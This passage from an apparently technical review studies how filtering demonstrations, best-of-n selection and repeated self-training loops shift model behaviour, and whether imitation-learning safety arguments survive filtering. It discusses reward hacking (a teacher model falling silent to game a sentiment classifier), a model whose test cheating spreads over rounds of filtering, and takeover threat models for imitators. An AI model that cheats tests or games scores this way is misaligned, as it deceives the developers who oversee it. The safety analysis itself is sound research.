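| Top 37.5% | 74% | 67% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 57% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 51% |

Stricter selection keeps raising the share of skilled agents among those selected when luck is normally distributed, but when luck is heavy-tailed the share soon starts to fall, and the top 1% are little better than a random draw. Nearly everyone at the very top has had such extreme luck that one extra point of skill makes no difference. Denrell and colleagues prove that the skilled share returns to its starting value as selection gets ever stricter exactly when luck has a "long tail", meaning that luck above some huge value is very probably above a slightly larger value too. The faulty scanners in Kwa and colleagues' setting have the same effect on recordings.

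Selection works much better if luck changes between tests. Denrell and colleagues prove that the skilled share then rises with every round of selection, whatever the distribution of luck. Suppose the warehouse rotates operators between stations each week and keeps only those who score above 1 in five separate weeks. Under the heavy-tailed distribution, a skilled operator passes each week with probability 1/2 and an unskilled one with probability 1/4. About 1.6% of operators pass all five tests, and 97% of them are skilled. If the warehouse instead chose the same number of operators by their five-week average, only about 51% would be skilled, because for this distribution an average varies as much as a single week's score.

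An earlier model by Denrell and Liu (2012) shows how success can make luck persist. Liu and Tsay (2023), in *A normative theory of luck*, explain that performance in the model depends on merit and on reinforcement, such as word of mouth, that amplifies small early differences. If reinforcement varies more than merit, the top performers tend to be those with the strongest reinforcement, and the tier just below has the highest average merit. Liu and Tsay cite an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008. Acts with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single, and those that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best predicted follow-ups. A warehouse could produce the same pattern by giving its best stations to whoever had a good first month, in which case the strictest filter on demonstrators would select for early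 luck.

### Estimating expertise

Some methods try to infer skill without a final score. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) fits a policy and each demonstrator's skill level together, without quality labels. Skill can vary by situation, so the model can learn grasping from one person and placing from another. The policy can outperform the best demonstrator. Because the method can favor a different expert in each situation, it performs a form of step-level selection as well as choosing among people.

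Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, object that inferring expertise without external labels is ill-posed, since two equally good people may act very differently and one person may vary between attempts. Their method learns from a small set of demonstrations that people have labeled by quality. It scores short segments of each new demonstration, ranks the demonstration by its share of good segments, and keeps the highest-ranked demonstrations whole. In an unlabeled set from people whose other demonstrations were in its training data, it found 43 of the 50 best.

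*CUPID* (2025) ranks whole demonstrations by their estimated effect on the trained robot's performance. It reports that intuitive quality measures can mislead and sometimes do worse than random selection. Better estimates make selection more effective, but they don't change the performance measure it is based on. If that measure is the item count, even a very accurate method will still favor operators who toss fragile goods.

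### Single steps: ratios multiply

Filtering whole attempts or people can't make full use of an attempt that was good only in parts. Suppose one operator picks items quickly and packs them slowly, another does the reverse, and their total times are equal. A filter on attempts can't choose between them, and a policy that imitates both without distinguishing them will be quick at both stages only a quarter of the time. A filter on steps can keep the quick picking and the quick packing, so a policy trained on those steps can combine them in a single attempt, which neither operator did.

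Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this combination "stitching", and show that methods based on the scores of whole attempts can't do it in general. They also construct a task of H steps in which finding a policy better than the demonstrators' requires roughly 10 to the power H/2 attempts, because sufficiently good attempts are that rare. A method that estimates the value of each step only needs data that includes the right individual actions. It can also average over many attempts to estimate which actions work, so lucky outcomes distort its results less.

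Advantage-weighted regression selects at the level of single steps, and *Quality over Quantity* also scores each recorded action separately. In reasoning tasks, a grader can accept or reject each line of an argument.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the density ratios multiply across steps. Suppose an attempt has 20 steps, and at each one the designer keeps only the better half of the actions. Each surviving action becomes twice as likely, so an attempt made up entirely of these actions becomes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as likely. The KL divergence is 20 bits. Keeping the better half of whole attempts instead gives a maximum ratio of 2 and a KL divergence of 1 bit.

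Success conditioning also changes the probabilities at every step, but its ratios don't compound in this way. Let V₁ be the base policy's chance of success at the start, V₂ its chance after the first action, and so on. In a task without luck, success conditioning multiplies the probability of the first action in a successful attempt by V₂/V₁, of the second by V₃/V₂, and of the last by 1/V₂₀. When these ratios are multiplied together, the intermediate terms cancel and leave 1/V₁, the usual cap. A step filter's ratios don't cancel because it filters each step separately.

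Suppose operators skip the barcode scan for half their items to save a second each time. If they decide independently for each item, about one in a million 20-item boxes goes out with nothing scanned. Keeping only the faster half of the boxes could raise this to at most two in a million, but filtering single steps for speed would leave every item unscanned. If the warehouse can trace a wrong shipment as long as the box contains at least one scanned item, the step filter removes a safeguard that the demonstrators almost always provided, even though it selects only actions they took all the time.

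Milder weighting changes each step less, but the changes still compound. Suppose every step offers two equally common actions, and exponential weighting makes the better one e times as likely as the other, raising its probability from 50% to 73%. Over 20 steps, the KL divergence is 3.2 bits, slightly less than for keeping the top tenth of attempts, but the largest density ratio is about 2,000 instead of 10.

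### Selecting blocks of text

Language-model developers can apply best-of-n one block of text at a time, drawing several continuations, keeping the best and repeating from there. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) found that this method needed far fewer samples per choice to reach about the same reward as selecting whole answers. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) explains that when reward adds up over a text, long texts tend to have nearly the same average reward, so unusually good ones are rare. According to Beirami and colleagues, selecting by block effectively scores an exponentially large number of complete texts.

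If a model generates two candidates for each of 20 blocks, it generates 40 blocks but chooses among about a million possible combinations. The amount of text generated is therefore a poor guide to the amount of optimization. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an upper bound on the KL divergence of 27.7 nats for choosing among 16 candidates for each 16-token block, compared with 1.8 nats for best-of-16 on a whole answer. Shorter blocks raise the bound, though the true divergence may be lower.

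### When judging steps is the better choice

Large density ratios are dangerous only to the extent that the score misses something, and judging steps may miss less than judging outcomes. Liu and Tsay describe outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by how someone made it. An outcome filter does this by design. It keeps the operator who reached into the running conveyor without consequence, and the solution in which two algebra mistakes cancelled out. A grader who checks whether each step is sound can reject both.

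Suppose that out of 100 answers to a mathematics problem, ten are correct with sound reasoning, five are correct with faulty reasoning, and the rest are wrong. Filtering on the final answer leaves a training set of 15 solutions, a third of them faulty. If a step grader then accepts all ten sound solutions and rejects four of the five faulty ones, the faulty share falls to 1 in 11.

This argument depends on the grader judging soundness rather than something that resembles it. If a grader scores confident wording slightly higher, it will do so at every step, and step-by-step selection will compound the bias. An estimated advantage has a different weakness. It usually predicts the same final score that an outcome filter uses, so it reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for what the score leaves out.

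A designer can also judge individual steps but keep or discard whole attempts, as Kuhar and colleagues do with their segments. If a grader rejects 3% of steps, independently of one another, about 54% of 20-step attempts pass. Keeping only those makes no attempt more than 1.8 times as common. If the grader rejects half of all steps, requiring every step to pass is as strict as filtering the steps separately, and either method can make an attempt about a million times as common. But only about one whole attempt in a million passes, so a designer who selects whole attempts runs out of data and notices the problem. Filtering the steps separately leaves half the data, so the same selection looks mild.

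## Theory: repeated filtering and stacked stages of selection

Developers usually select more than once. The warehouse company might train a robot on its best recordings, then have the robot propose several plans for each box and carry out the one with the highest predicted score. The company might then filter the robot's attempts to train next year's model. Each stage may select only mildly. Simple rules give the combined strength of the stages if every stage uses the same score, every model copies its data exactly, and luck plays no part.

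### Adding up stages that share a score

Top fractions multiply. Keeping the best half of the recordings, and then the best half of those, leaves the best quarter.

Sample sizes also multiply when best-of-n stages are stacked. Let u again be the share of base attempts that score below a given attempt. The best of n base samples scores below that attempt with probability uⁿ, and so does a single sample from a model trained on such winners. The best of m samples from that model scores below it with probability u^(mn), the same as for the best of mn base samples. A model trained on best-of-4 winners and then run with best-of-8 therefore behaves like the base policy run with best-of-32.

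When exponential weighting is repeated, the exponents add, so weighting twice by exp(R/β) is the same as weighting once by exp(2R/β), which halves the temperature. The KL divergence from the original distribution more than doubles. If scores are normally distributed, the divergence in nats is half the square of the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations. A stage that raises the mean by one standard deviation therefore gives a divergence of 0.5 nats, and two such stages give a total of 2 nats.

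To see where the extra nat comes from, let b be the base policy, p₁ the policy after one stage and p₂ the policy after two. Then

KL(p₂‖b) = KL(p₂‖p₁) + E_p₂[log(p₁/b)]

The last term resembles the divergence of the first stage but averages over p₂ instead of p₁. This average is higher because the second stage favours attempts that the first stage had already made more common. In the normal example, it is 1.5 nats instead of 0.5.

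The largest density ratio is easier to track across stages than the KL divergence. Each attempt's final ratio is the product of its ratios at every stage, so the largest final ratio can't exceed the product of the largest ratios at each stage. Adding the logarithms of the caps on each stage's ratio therefore gives an upper bound on the logarithm of the final ratio. Adding the stages' KL divergences can underestimate the total divergence.

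### A two-stage pipeline

Suppose a developer keeps the top 25% of demonstrations, trains a model on them, and has the deployed system choose the best of 16 samples from that model. The filter can make a behaviour at most 4 times as common, and best-of-16 can make it at most 16 times as common. Together they can make it at most 64 times as common as it was among the original demonstrators, which is 6 bits. The KL divergence is lower, at about 4.65 bits, with 2 bits from the filter and 2.65 from best-of-16. These add exactly here because the filter raised the probability of every surviving demonstration by the same factor.

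Reversing the order changes the average but not the cap. A developer could draw 16 attempts per task, keep the best one, and then train only on the top quarter of those winners.

| Selection | Largest ratio | KL divergence (bits) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-64 | 64 | 4.58 | 31 |
| Top 25%, then best-of-16 | 64 | 4.65 | 32 |
| Best-of-16, then top 25% of winners | 64 | 5.81 | 55 |
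| Top 1/64 | 64 | 6 | 63 |

An evaluator who compares the deployed system only with the trained model would find a cap of 16 and a divergence of 2.65 bits. Those figures are correct, but they omit the demonstration filter's effect. If one in 1,000 of the original demonstrators disabled a safety sensor to work faster, an evaluator who applied the cap to that base rate would calculate a maximum of 1.6%, while the whole pipeline could raise the rate to 6.4%.

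Best-of-16 also amplifies copying errors that score well. Suppose the trained model does something in 0.1% of its attempts that no demonstrator ever did, and this scores higher than anything else. Best-of-16 then picks it 1.6% of the time. This is still less than 16 times the trained model's rate, but the ratio to the demonstrators' rate is infinite because their rate is zero.

### When the stages use different scores

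The caps of successive filters multiply even when the filters use different scores. If one filter keeps the fastest half of the recordings and a second keeps the half of those with the least damage, each surviving recording's share of the data is four times what it was originally. The choice of second score affects which recordings survive, but not how far a hard filter shifts the data distribution.

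For exponential weighting, the total distance from the base policy depends on how the scores are related. If two scores are normally distributed with correlation ρ under the base policy, and weighting by each on its own would move the policy 0.5 nats, then applying both stages moves it 1 + ρ nats. That is 2 nats if the scores are the same, 1 if they are independent, and 0 if they are exact opposites, because the second stage undoes the first.

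A short calculation shows what a stage does to a quantity it doesn't select for. If a stage weights attempts by w, the average of any other quantity f becomes E[fw]/E[w], so it changes by

Cov(f, w) / E[w]

The covariance and the average for each stage must be calculated from the attempts that enter it, because selection can change the sign of the covariance. Among all 1,000 warehouse recordings, speed and care may go together because veterans are better at both. The top 100 include 15 in which the operator tossed fragile goods. If those 15 have the highest item counts, a second top-tenth filter leaves ten recordings that all show tossing, so the share with tossing rises from 2% to 15% after the first filter and to 100% after the second.

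A second filter that checks for damage would instead reduce tossing. If it removed 12 of the 15 tossing recordings and three of the other 85, tossing would fall to 3.5% of the remaining recordings. Russo's measure of alignment between the proxy and the true objective also depends on the current policy, so a designer who measured alignment before the first round would have to measure it again before the second.

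### Many small rounds

Keeping the best 90% of attempts can make an act at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as frequent. If a developer retrains on the kept attempts, filters new attempts from the trained model the same way, and repeats, the cap after 50 rounds is (1/0.9)^50, or about 194. An act that the original demonstrators performed once in a million attempts could then reach about one in 5,000.

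The developer may not notice how much selection has accumulated, because each round starts with 1,000 fresh attempts and the training set always contains 900. Filtering the same 1,000 recordings 50 times at that rate would leave about five.

For softer rules, summing the KL divergences of the rounds greatly understates the total divergence from the base policy. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, which has a divergence of 8.6 bits, but the divergences of the ten rounds sum to only 2.8 bits. The gap grows with the number of rounds. If scores are normal and each round of exponential weighting moves the policy 0.01 nats from the previous one, 50 rounds move it 25 nats from the base policy, but the steps sum to only 0.5 nats. A KL limit measured from the latest model each round therefore sets no fixed limit on the total. To limit the total, the developer has to keep the original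 base model and measure divergence from it.

### What repeated success conditioning converges to

In a problem with a single decision, success conditioning multiplies each action's probability by its success rate R(a) and rescales. After k rounds, the probability of action a is

b(a) R(a)ᵏ / (sum of b R ᵏ over all actions)

In the earlier two-armed bandit with success rates of 0.495 and 0.505, one round closed only 1% of the gap to the best policy. Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. The policy picks that arm 75% of the time after 55 rounds, 90% after 110 and 99% after 230. By then its KL divergence from the base policy is 0.92 bits, while the divergences of the 230 rounds, each measured from the previous round's policy, add up to about 0.007 bits.

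Larger differences in success rate change the model much faster. Suppose a model cheats on a test once in a million attempts, cheating always passes, and honest attempts pass half the time. The odds of cheating then double every round. After ten rounds the model cheats only once in about 1,000 attempts, but after 20 it cheats in half of them, and after 27 in 99%. A developer who inspected 100 samples after each of the first ten rounds would probably see no cheating.

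Tasks with many steps have no such simple formula, because the value of an early action changes as later behaviour improves. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that repeated reward-weighted regression still converges to the best possible policy. The proof requires positive rewards and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. It also assumes an exact fit in every situation, which rules out a neural network that has to generalize. The gap to the best policy eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round if there are finitely many situations and actions, but it can shrink more slowly if actions are continuous.

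Štrupl and colleagues also warn against transforming rewards nonlinearly, for example with an exponential, because this can change which policy is best. In the earlier example, a safe action always scores 0.9, and a gamble scores 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. Repeatedly weighting attempts by their score leads to always choosing the safe action, but repeatedly weighting them by exp(score/0.04) leads to always gambling, because the gamble's average weight is then about 1.2 times the safe action's.

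Russo left open whether repeated rounds of success conditioning converge. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) settled this for tasks with finitely many situations and actions. The success rate converges to that of the best policy that uses only actions the base policy might take, provided the base policy has some chance of success from every situation and the expected rewards are finite and well defined.

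For single decisions, Brun and Sun prove that the number of rounds needed to get within ε of the best success rate grows only with log(1/ε). In the bandit, their formula guarantees a gap of at most 0.0001 after 461 rounds, and the gap actually gets that small after 230. For longer tasks in which later rewards count less, their bound on the number of rounds grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent can be very large. If each step discounts future rewards by 10%, and the best initial action is worth at least half the maximum in every situation, the exponent is about 98. This is a worst-case upper bound, so it is a poor guide to how long ordinary training would take.

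Brun and Sun describe slow convergence as a possible advantage, since the policy never changes drastically and never takes an action that the base policy excluded. But for safety, the endpoint matters as well as the speed. In a task without luck, one round of success filtering caps the density ratio. With unlimited rounds, the only remaining limit is the base policy's support, which may exclude nothing for a language model.

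The convergence proofs also assume exact averages, whereas a real training set is a finite sample. Russo points out that success conditioning has no built-in exploration and could stall on a poor policy. If each round of the bandit used only 50 successful pulls, chance would often outweigh the small difference between the arms. A standard approximation from population genetics gives about a 27% probability that the worse arm would take over completely. Once an arm disappears from the data, exact imitation never chooses it again.

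### Retraining on the outputs people choose

A loop of this kind can form without anyone designing it. The image generator Midjourney shows users four images for each prompt and lets them choose one to enlarge. The JourneyDB dataset collects the enlarged images, and developers can train later models on them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when a model repeatedly trains on outputs chosen this way.

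In their model, a user sees K images and picks one, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the image's appeal. This is soft best-of-n, so no image can become more than K times as common in one round. When K is very large, one round weights the distribution of images by exp(r), and t rounds weight it by exp(t × r). The result after t rounds is the optimum of KL-regularized reward maximization at temperature 1/t. In this limit, ten rounds of copying popular images have the same result as explicitly maximizing appeal with a tenth of the KL penalty that matches one round, although the training program never receives a measure of appeal.

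Ferbach and colleagues prove that the loop converges to the base distribution restricted to the images with the highest appeal, if the original model had any chance of producing them. They tested this with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In each round, the generator made 50,000 images and trained on the 2,500 that a simulated user selected. When the simulated user preferred images that a classifier labelled as airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

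In another of their experiments, the simulated user preferred images that the classifier was confident about, whatever the class. The class proportions still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. The score wasn't based on class, but repeated selection amplified its slight correlation with class.

### Fresh reference data as a brake

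A developer can limit the accumulation by adding data from outside the loop in every round. Let α be the share of each training set that comes from a fixed reference distribution, such as the original demonstrations, and suppose the loop starts from that distribution. If one round of selection can raise a behaviour's probability by at most a factor K, its largest density ratio u after the next round satisfies

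new u ≤ α + (1 − α) × K × old u

When (1 − α) × K is below 1, the ratio cannot exceed α / (1 − (1 − α)K), however many rounds follow. With a choice among four images (K = 4) and 90% reference data (α = 0.9), the limit is 1.5. Ferbach and colleagues prove the corresponding bound on KL divergence, which is the logarithm of this limit, or about 0.58 bits in this example.

The same calculation applies to hard filters, with 1/q in place of K. For a filter that keeps the best 90%, a reference share of 20% holds the ratio below 1.8 for any number of rounds, compared with 194 after 50 rounds without reference data.

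Stricter filters need far more reference data. Suppose a one-in-a-million act always gets the top score and the designer keeps the top tenth of attempts. With 95% reference data, the act never becomes more than 1.9 times as common. With 50%, it becomes about five times as common each round and makes up half of all attempts after nine rounds. The reference data keep it from rising above about half, but that limit is too high if the act is dangerous.

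*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) proves a related result for raters who disagree and choose inconsistently. If the reference share exceeds 1 − 1/K, or 75% for four candidates, the loop converges to a single distribution from any starting point, and small changes in the raters' preferences change the result only slightly. Without reference data, the loop also converges, but its endpoint is unstable. In the bandit, for example, swapping success rates of 0.495 and 0.505 would completely reverse the outcome.

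The 75% threshold is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with classifier confidence, Ferbach and colleagues used a mix of two-thirds real images and one-third selected images. The classes stayed roughly balanced, while the average score rose and then levelled off.

### Raters who disagree, sabotage or change their minds

Reference data limit how far the loop can move, but the raters determine the direction. In the model of Zhao and colleagues, when there are many candidates, an image spreads according to the exponential of its appeal, averaged across raters. Suppose every rater gives one image an appeal of 1, while another gets 2 from half the raters and −1 from the rest. The divisive image has a lower average appeal, 0.5, but its average exponential is 3.9 compared with 2.7 for the other image, so repeated selection favours the divisive one.

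Some raters may be hostile. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that pays people to make bad choices on a competitor's platform. The covariance rule for stages with different scores applies here too. The honest raters' average reward keeps rising if the hostile raters' preferences have a positive covariance with theirs, but may fall if the covariance is negative.

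Wei and Zhang conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence, because their guarantee that the model does at least as well as the real data no longer holds. Their result is a lower bound, so it doesn't show that the model must get worse. The cap on the density ratio still holds, since choosing one image out of four can't make any image more than four times as common, no matter who chooses. With 90% real data, even a fully hostile group of raters couldn't make a harmful image more than 1.5 times as common as in the original data.

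Preferences can also shift towards whatever the model produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie et al., 2026) proves that when this happens and there is no reference data, almost any kind of output can come to dominate permanently if it starts far enough ahead. In one CIFAR-10 run, simulated users initially preferred airplanes, and the share of airplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead. With 90% reference data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

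Wei and colleagues also prove that enough reference data leads to the same result from every starting point. At the selection strength in these runs, their theorem requires selected images to make up less than one part in ten billion of the training set. The experiments used 10%, so this worst-case theorem doesn't explain their stability.

The choice of reference data can matter as much as the quantity. In another test, Wei and colleagues wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8% of the output. A reference set with equal numbers of all ten classes failed at a 50% share, leaving ships at 5.9%. A reference set chosen to protect those four classes succeeded at a 33% share, with all four above 8% after 20 rounds.

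All of these results require reference data that the loop doesn't change. Data from the web may not qualify, because they increasingly include the outputs of other models. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) study two models that train on each other's selected outputs. Selecting more strictly for what one model's users like changes the other model's training data, and the other model's outputs then return to the first model's training set. They show that this can leave the first model's users less satisfied than weaker selection would. A large enough share of real data in both training sets makes the pair of models converge, but convergence doesn't ensure that either model behaves as its users prefer.

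## Argument: does the case for safe imitation survive light filtering?

Suppose the warehouse company filters its recordings once and lightly, dropping the worst 10%, or at most the worst half. Cohen and Hutter's argument that imitation is safe concerns a learner that copies humans as they are. Whether the argument also applies to this company's robot depends on which of its premises the filter affects.

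### The argument from human precedent

Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced imitator of humans very likely wouldn't take control of humanity and then let it die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, they note, and very few humans who had it would accept human extinction. An imitator that did both would therefore be an extremely poor imitation, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which are trained to be competent rather than to resemble humans.

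One objection is that humans may have failed to take over the world because they couldn't, not because they didn't want to. History would then be weak evidence of what an imitator with much greater abilities would do. The objection is weaker for a robot that packs boxes at human speed than for a system that runs thousands of fast copies of itself. The claim that few people would accept extinction doesn't depend on ability, but it is a guess about people in a position nobody has ever held.

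To cover lesser harms as well as extinction, the case for safe imitation needs four premises. The first two are that no demonstrator ever took the catastrophic action and that the demonstrators rarely did anything harmful. The third is that the learner copies them accurately, even in situations that the recordings don't cover. The fourth is that the learner has no reason to treat the score as a goal.

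### What the formal bound guarantees

In an earlier paper with Neel Nanda, Cohen and Hutter proved a bound on harmful events for one cautious learner. The learner keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator and weights them by how well they have predicted past actions. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the best-supported candidates gives it. If three of these candidates give an action probabilities of 30%, 20% and 1%, the learner takes it unaided 1% of the time. When the candidates disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the learner asks the demonstrator what to do.

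This was tested on a simulated travel agent who picks restaurants for three fussy clients, with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

As the demonstrator's probability of causing a harmful event approaches zero, so does the main theorem's upper limit on the probability of that event. The theorem doesn't assume that the environment restarts after a mistake or that there is a limit on how bad an event can be.

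But the limit shrinks extremely slowly. Suppose there are two possible actions, the true model starts with half the weight, and the learner's settings guarantee a 90% chance that the true model always stays among the top candidates. Even for a single step, the limit is below 100% only if the demonstrator's probability of the event is below about 10⁻⁴³. For 1,000 steps, that threshold is about 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰. The theorem therefore shows that safe imitation is possible in principle, but it can't be used to certify a particular robot.

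A light filter hardly affects this formula, since doubling an event's probability changes little on that scale. However, the learner has to consult the demonstrator during the task, when the operator being asked for the next move hasn't yet produced an outcome to filter. The company could send questions only to its better operators, and the theorem would then apply with those operators as the demonstrator, but there is no equivalent for filtering whole attempts. The theorem also assumes that the true demonstrator is among the candidates, which Cohen and Hutter consider infeasible in many contexts.

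### What a light filter does to the data

The first premise holds however strong the filtering is, because deleting recordings can't add one in which somebody takes over the world. The goal of training is still a policy that nobody could distinguish from the humans in the remaining recordings.

This reasoning doesn't apply directly when the demonstrator is a model, as when a developer fine-tunes a language model on its own best answers. The fact that humans have never done something is then only indirect evidence about what the demonstrator does, so the developer needs to examine the model's behaviour separately.

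Filtering weakens the second premise by a factor of at most 1.11 when it keeps the best 90% of attempts, and at most 2 when it keeps the best half. An act that operators perform once in a million attempts would remain very rare. The exact guarantee can still disappear, because under Carey's theorem only exact imitation has a guarantee if hidden rewards have no limit in either direction.

As in the earlier conveyor example, luck can make even a light filter dangerous. Suppose the conveyor jams in only 1,000 of 10,000 attempts, and only one of those 1,000 succeeds, because the operator reached into the machine. Keeping only the successes removes just under 10% of the data, but an exact imitator of the remaining data would reach in after every jam, or in 10% of all attempts instead of 0.01%.

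The company could detect the problem by calculating the survival rate for each kind of situation. Here 90% of all attempts survive the filter, but only 0.1% of those with a jam do.

### Whether the learner might adopt the score as a goal

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) raises a doubt about the third and fourth premises that applies even without a filter. Human decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should learn something like that planning process, though probably not an exact copy. A human might plan only a few steps ahead, or want only a limited amount of something, and the model might learn a version without those limits. Krueger is quite uncertain how much this matters, and allows that errors in copying a human may be fairly harmless.

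Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this argument that they call the simplicity of optimality. It holds that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler description than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations will choose the first. They reply that a predictor has to fit its whole dataset, and a model that predicts human behaviour in most contexts but perfect optimization in a few is more complex than one that predicts human behaviour throughout.

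They concede that this reply fails if the whole dataset contains only optimal actions, but they doubt that anyone could build such a dataset, because people generally can't recognize optimal actions. An outcome filter can remove low-scoring attempts without recognizing optimal actions. Many of these attempts contain obvious mistakes, so the filter removes evidence against the hypothesis that the demonstrators were optimizing the score.

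A light filter can't remove all that evidence if mistakes are common. Suppose 600 of 1,000 recordings contain a visible mistake. If the company keeps 900 recordings, at least 500 of them contain one. If it keeps 500, at least 100 do. Only a filter that keeps 400 or fewer, such as one that keeps the best 100, could leave none.

Part of Cohen and Hutter's reply doesn't depend on mistakes. They point out that no human has ever behaved optimally in the sense of taking over the world just to make sure of succeeding. Even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like that. The best packer in the warehouse still works at human speed with the equipment provided. A top-scoring recording is therefore still strong evidence against unlimited optimization, however strict the filter is.

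The case for safe imitation is weaker against a more ordinary failure, in which the learner infers that speed matters more than care. Suppose speed and care conflict once in each of 100 recordings, and the operators choose speed in 50 and care in 50. Suppose also that the learner considers only two rules. Under "speed first", a worker chooses speed in 60% of such conflicts, and under "care first", in 40%. The full data favor neither rule. If the filter drops ten of the careful recordings, the remaining 50 fast and 40 careful ones favor "speed first" by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1.

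In familiar conflicts this learner would choose speed about 60% of the time, close to the operators' rate. But the two rules might differ far more in a new situation, such as the first time the robot could save time by switching off a sensor. The cap on density ratios wouldn't limit the difference there, because it applies only to behaviour that the recordings cover. A more flexible learner could fit the observed 56% share of fast choices without adopting either rule, so the example shows only that this failure is possible. Experiments are needed to find out how real networks generalize from filtered data.

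There is also a statistical reason to model the score. *Learning to answer from correct demonstrations* studies a learner that sees only good answers to questions, and assumes that the rule for judging answers belongs to a limited class. It shows that maximizing the likelihood of the demonstrated answers, as ordinary behaviour cloning does, can fail in this setting. A method that uses the assumption about the judging rule learns to answer nearly as well as the demonstrator, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. This suggests that representing the score could sometimes help a network predict filtered data, but it doesn't show that a cloned network would come to do so by itself, since the method was designed to use that assumption.

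### What a learned imitator leaves possible

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* challenges the premise that an imitator copies accurately. Cohen and colleagues consider a reward-maximizing agent with a KL penalty that keeps it close to an imitator of trusted humans. They ask whether the penalty also keeps the agent close to the humans themselves.

KL divergence doesn't guarantee this because it doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance from A to C is at most the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Suppose the operators never switch off the collision sensor, but a model trained to copy them switches it off once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence that imitation training minimizes, from the operators to the model, is only 0.001 nats. An agent identical to the model has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the operators, because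 it sometimes does something they never do.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. Under the theorem, if something happens that has never happened before and that a short program can describe, some policy can come as close as we like to the highest achievable score while keeping its KL divergence from the imitator below a limit. In bits, that limit is roughly the length of a program that describes the event, the score and a search for high-scoring actions, plus the length of a number that sets the target score.

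The proof pairs every candidate model of the demonstrator with a twin that predicts the same actions until the new event occurs, then predicts near-optimal pursuit of the score. If the extra instructions take 30 bits, the twin starts with about a billionth of the original's weight. Earlier data can't change that ratio, because both models have made the same predictions. After the event, the imitator therefore assigns a probability of at least about one in a billion to near-optimal pursuit of the score, even if no human would ever behave that way. An agent allowed a KL divergence of up to 30 bits (about 21 nats) from the imitator could pursue the score this way every time.

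Real instructions would probably be much longer than 30 bits. But collecting more demonstrations barely helps, because the limit depends on the simplest event that hasn't happened yet. The complexity of that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

No real system is an ideal imitator of this kind, so Cohen and colleagues also tested a language model, Mixtral-8x7B. The model produced conversations between a teacher and a student, and they used reinforcement learning to train the teacher to get replies that a sentiment classifier rated as positive. The total KL budget for a 256-token conversation was 10 or 20 nats.

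With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, the original model also gave silence a high probability, so staying silent used very little more. Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare this policy with the original model, and it rated the original model's teaching as better in 89% of comparisons.

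The 10-nat teacher also moved towards silence, though less consistently. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make something that happens once in 22,000 conversations happen every time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are silent even that often, so the imitator probably made silence more likely than it is among humans. The experiment supports their claim that an agent can steer an imitator into simple behaviour unlike a human's with a small budget of nats. As they acknowledge, it doesn't test the claim that maximizing the score is itself simple, because silence is simple for other reasons.

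The proposed remedy is to measure KL divergence from the cautious imitator that asks for help. With high probability, that imitator never gives an action more probability than the real demonstrator does, so a policy that stays close to it stays at least as close to the demonstrator. The new principle is "Don't do anything I mightn't do". Nobody yet has a practical way to build such an imitator for a large model, and the resulting agent would sometimes have to stop and wait for a human.

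### Why one filter is weaker than a reward maximizer

The theorem requires an agent that searches for the unlikely behaviour and then makes it common. One round of filtering human recordings includes no such search. The company selects recordings before the model copies them, so the filter can't favour the model's copying errors. If the model assigns a one-in-a-billion chance to pursuing the score after some new event, it will do so about once in a billion such events.

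The risk is slightly greater if the developer filters the model's own attempts, because these can include its errors. Even then, keeping the best half could at most double the rate of any error. It would take about 30 such rounds, each with fresh attempts, to match the agent with a 30-bit budget, so this protection depends on the developer stopping early.

The missing triangle inequality does carry over to filtering. A developer might train one model on all the recordings and another on the best half, and find that they differ by less than 1 bit. That small difference between the models doesn't rule out that both do something the operators never did.

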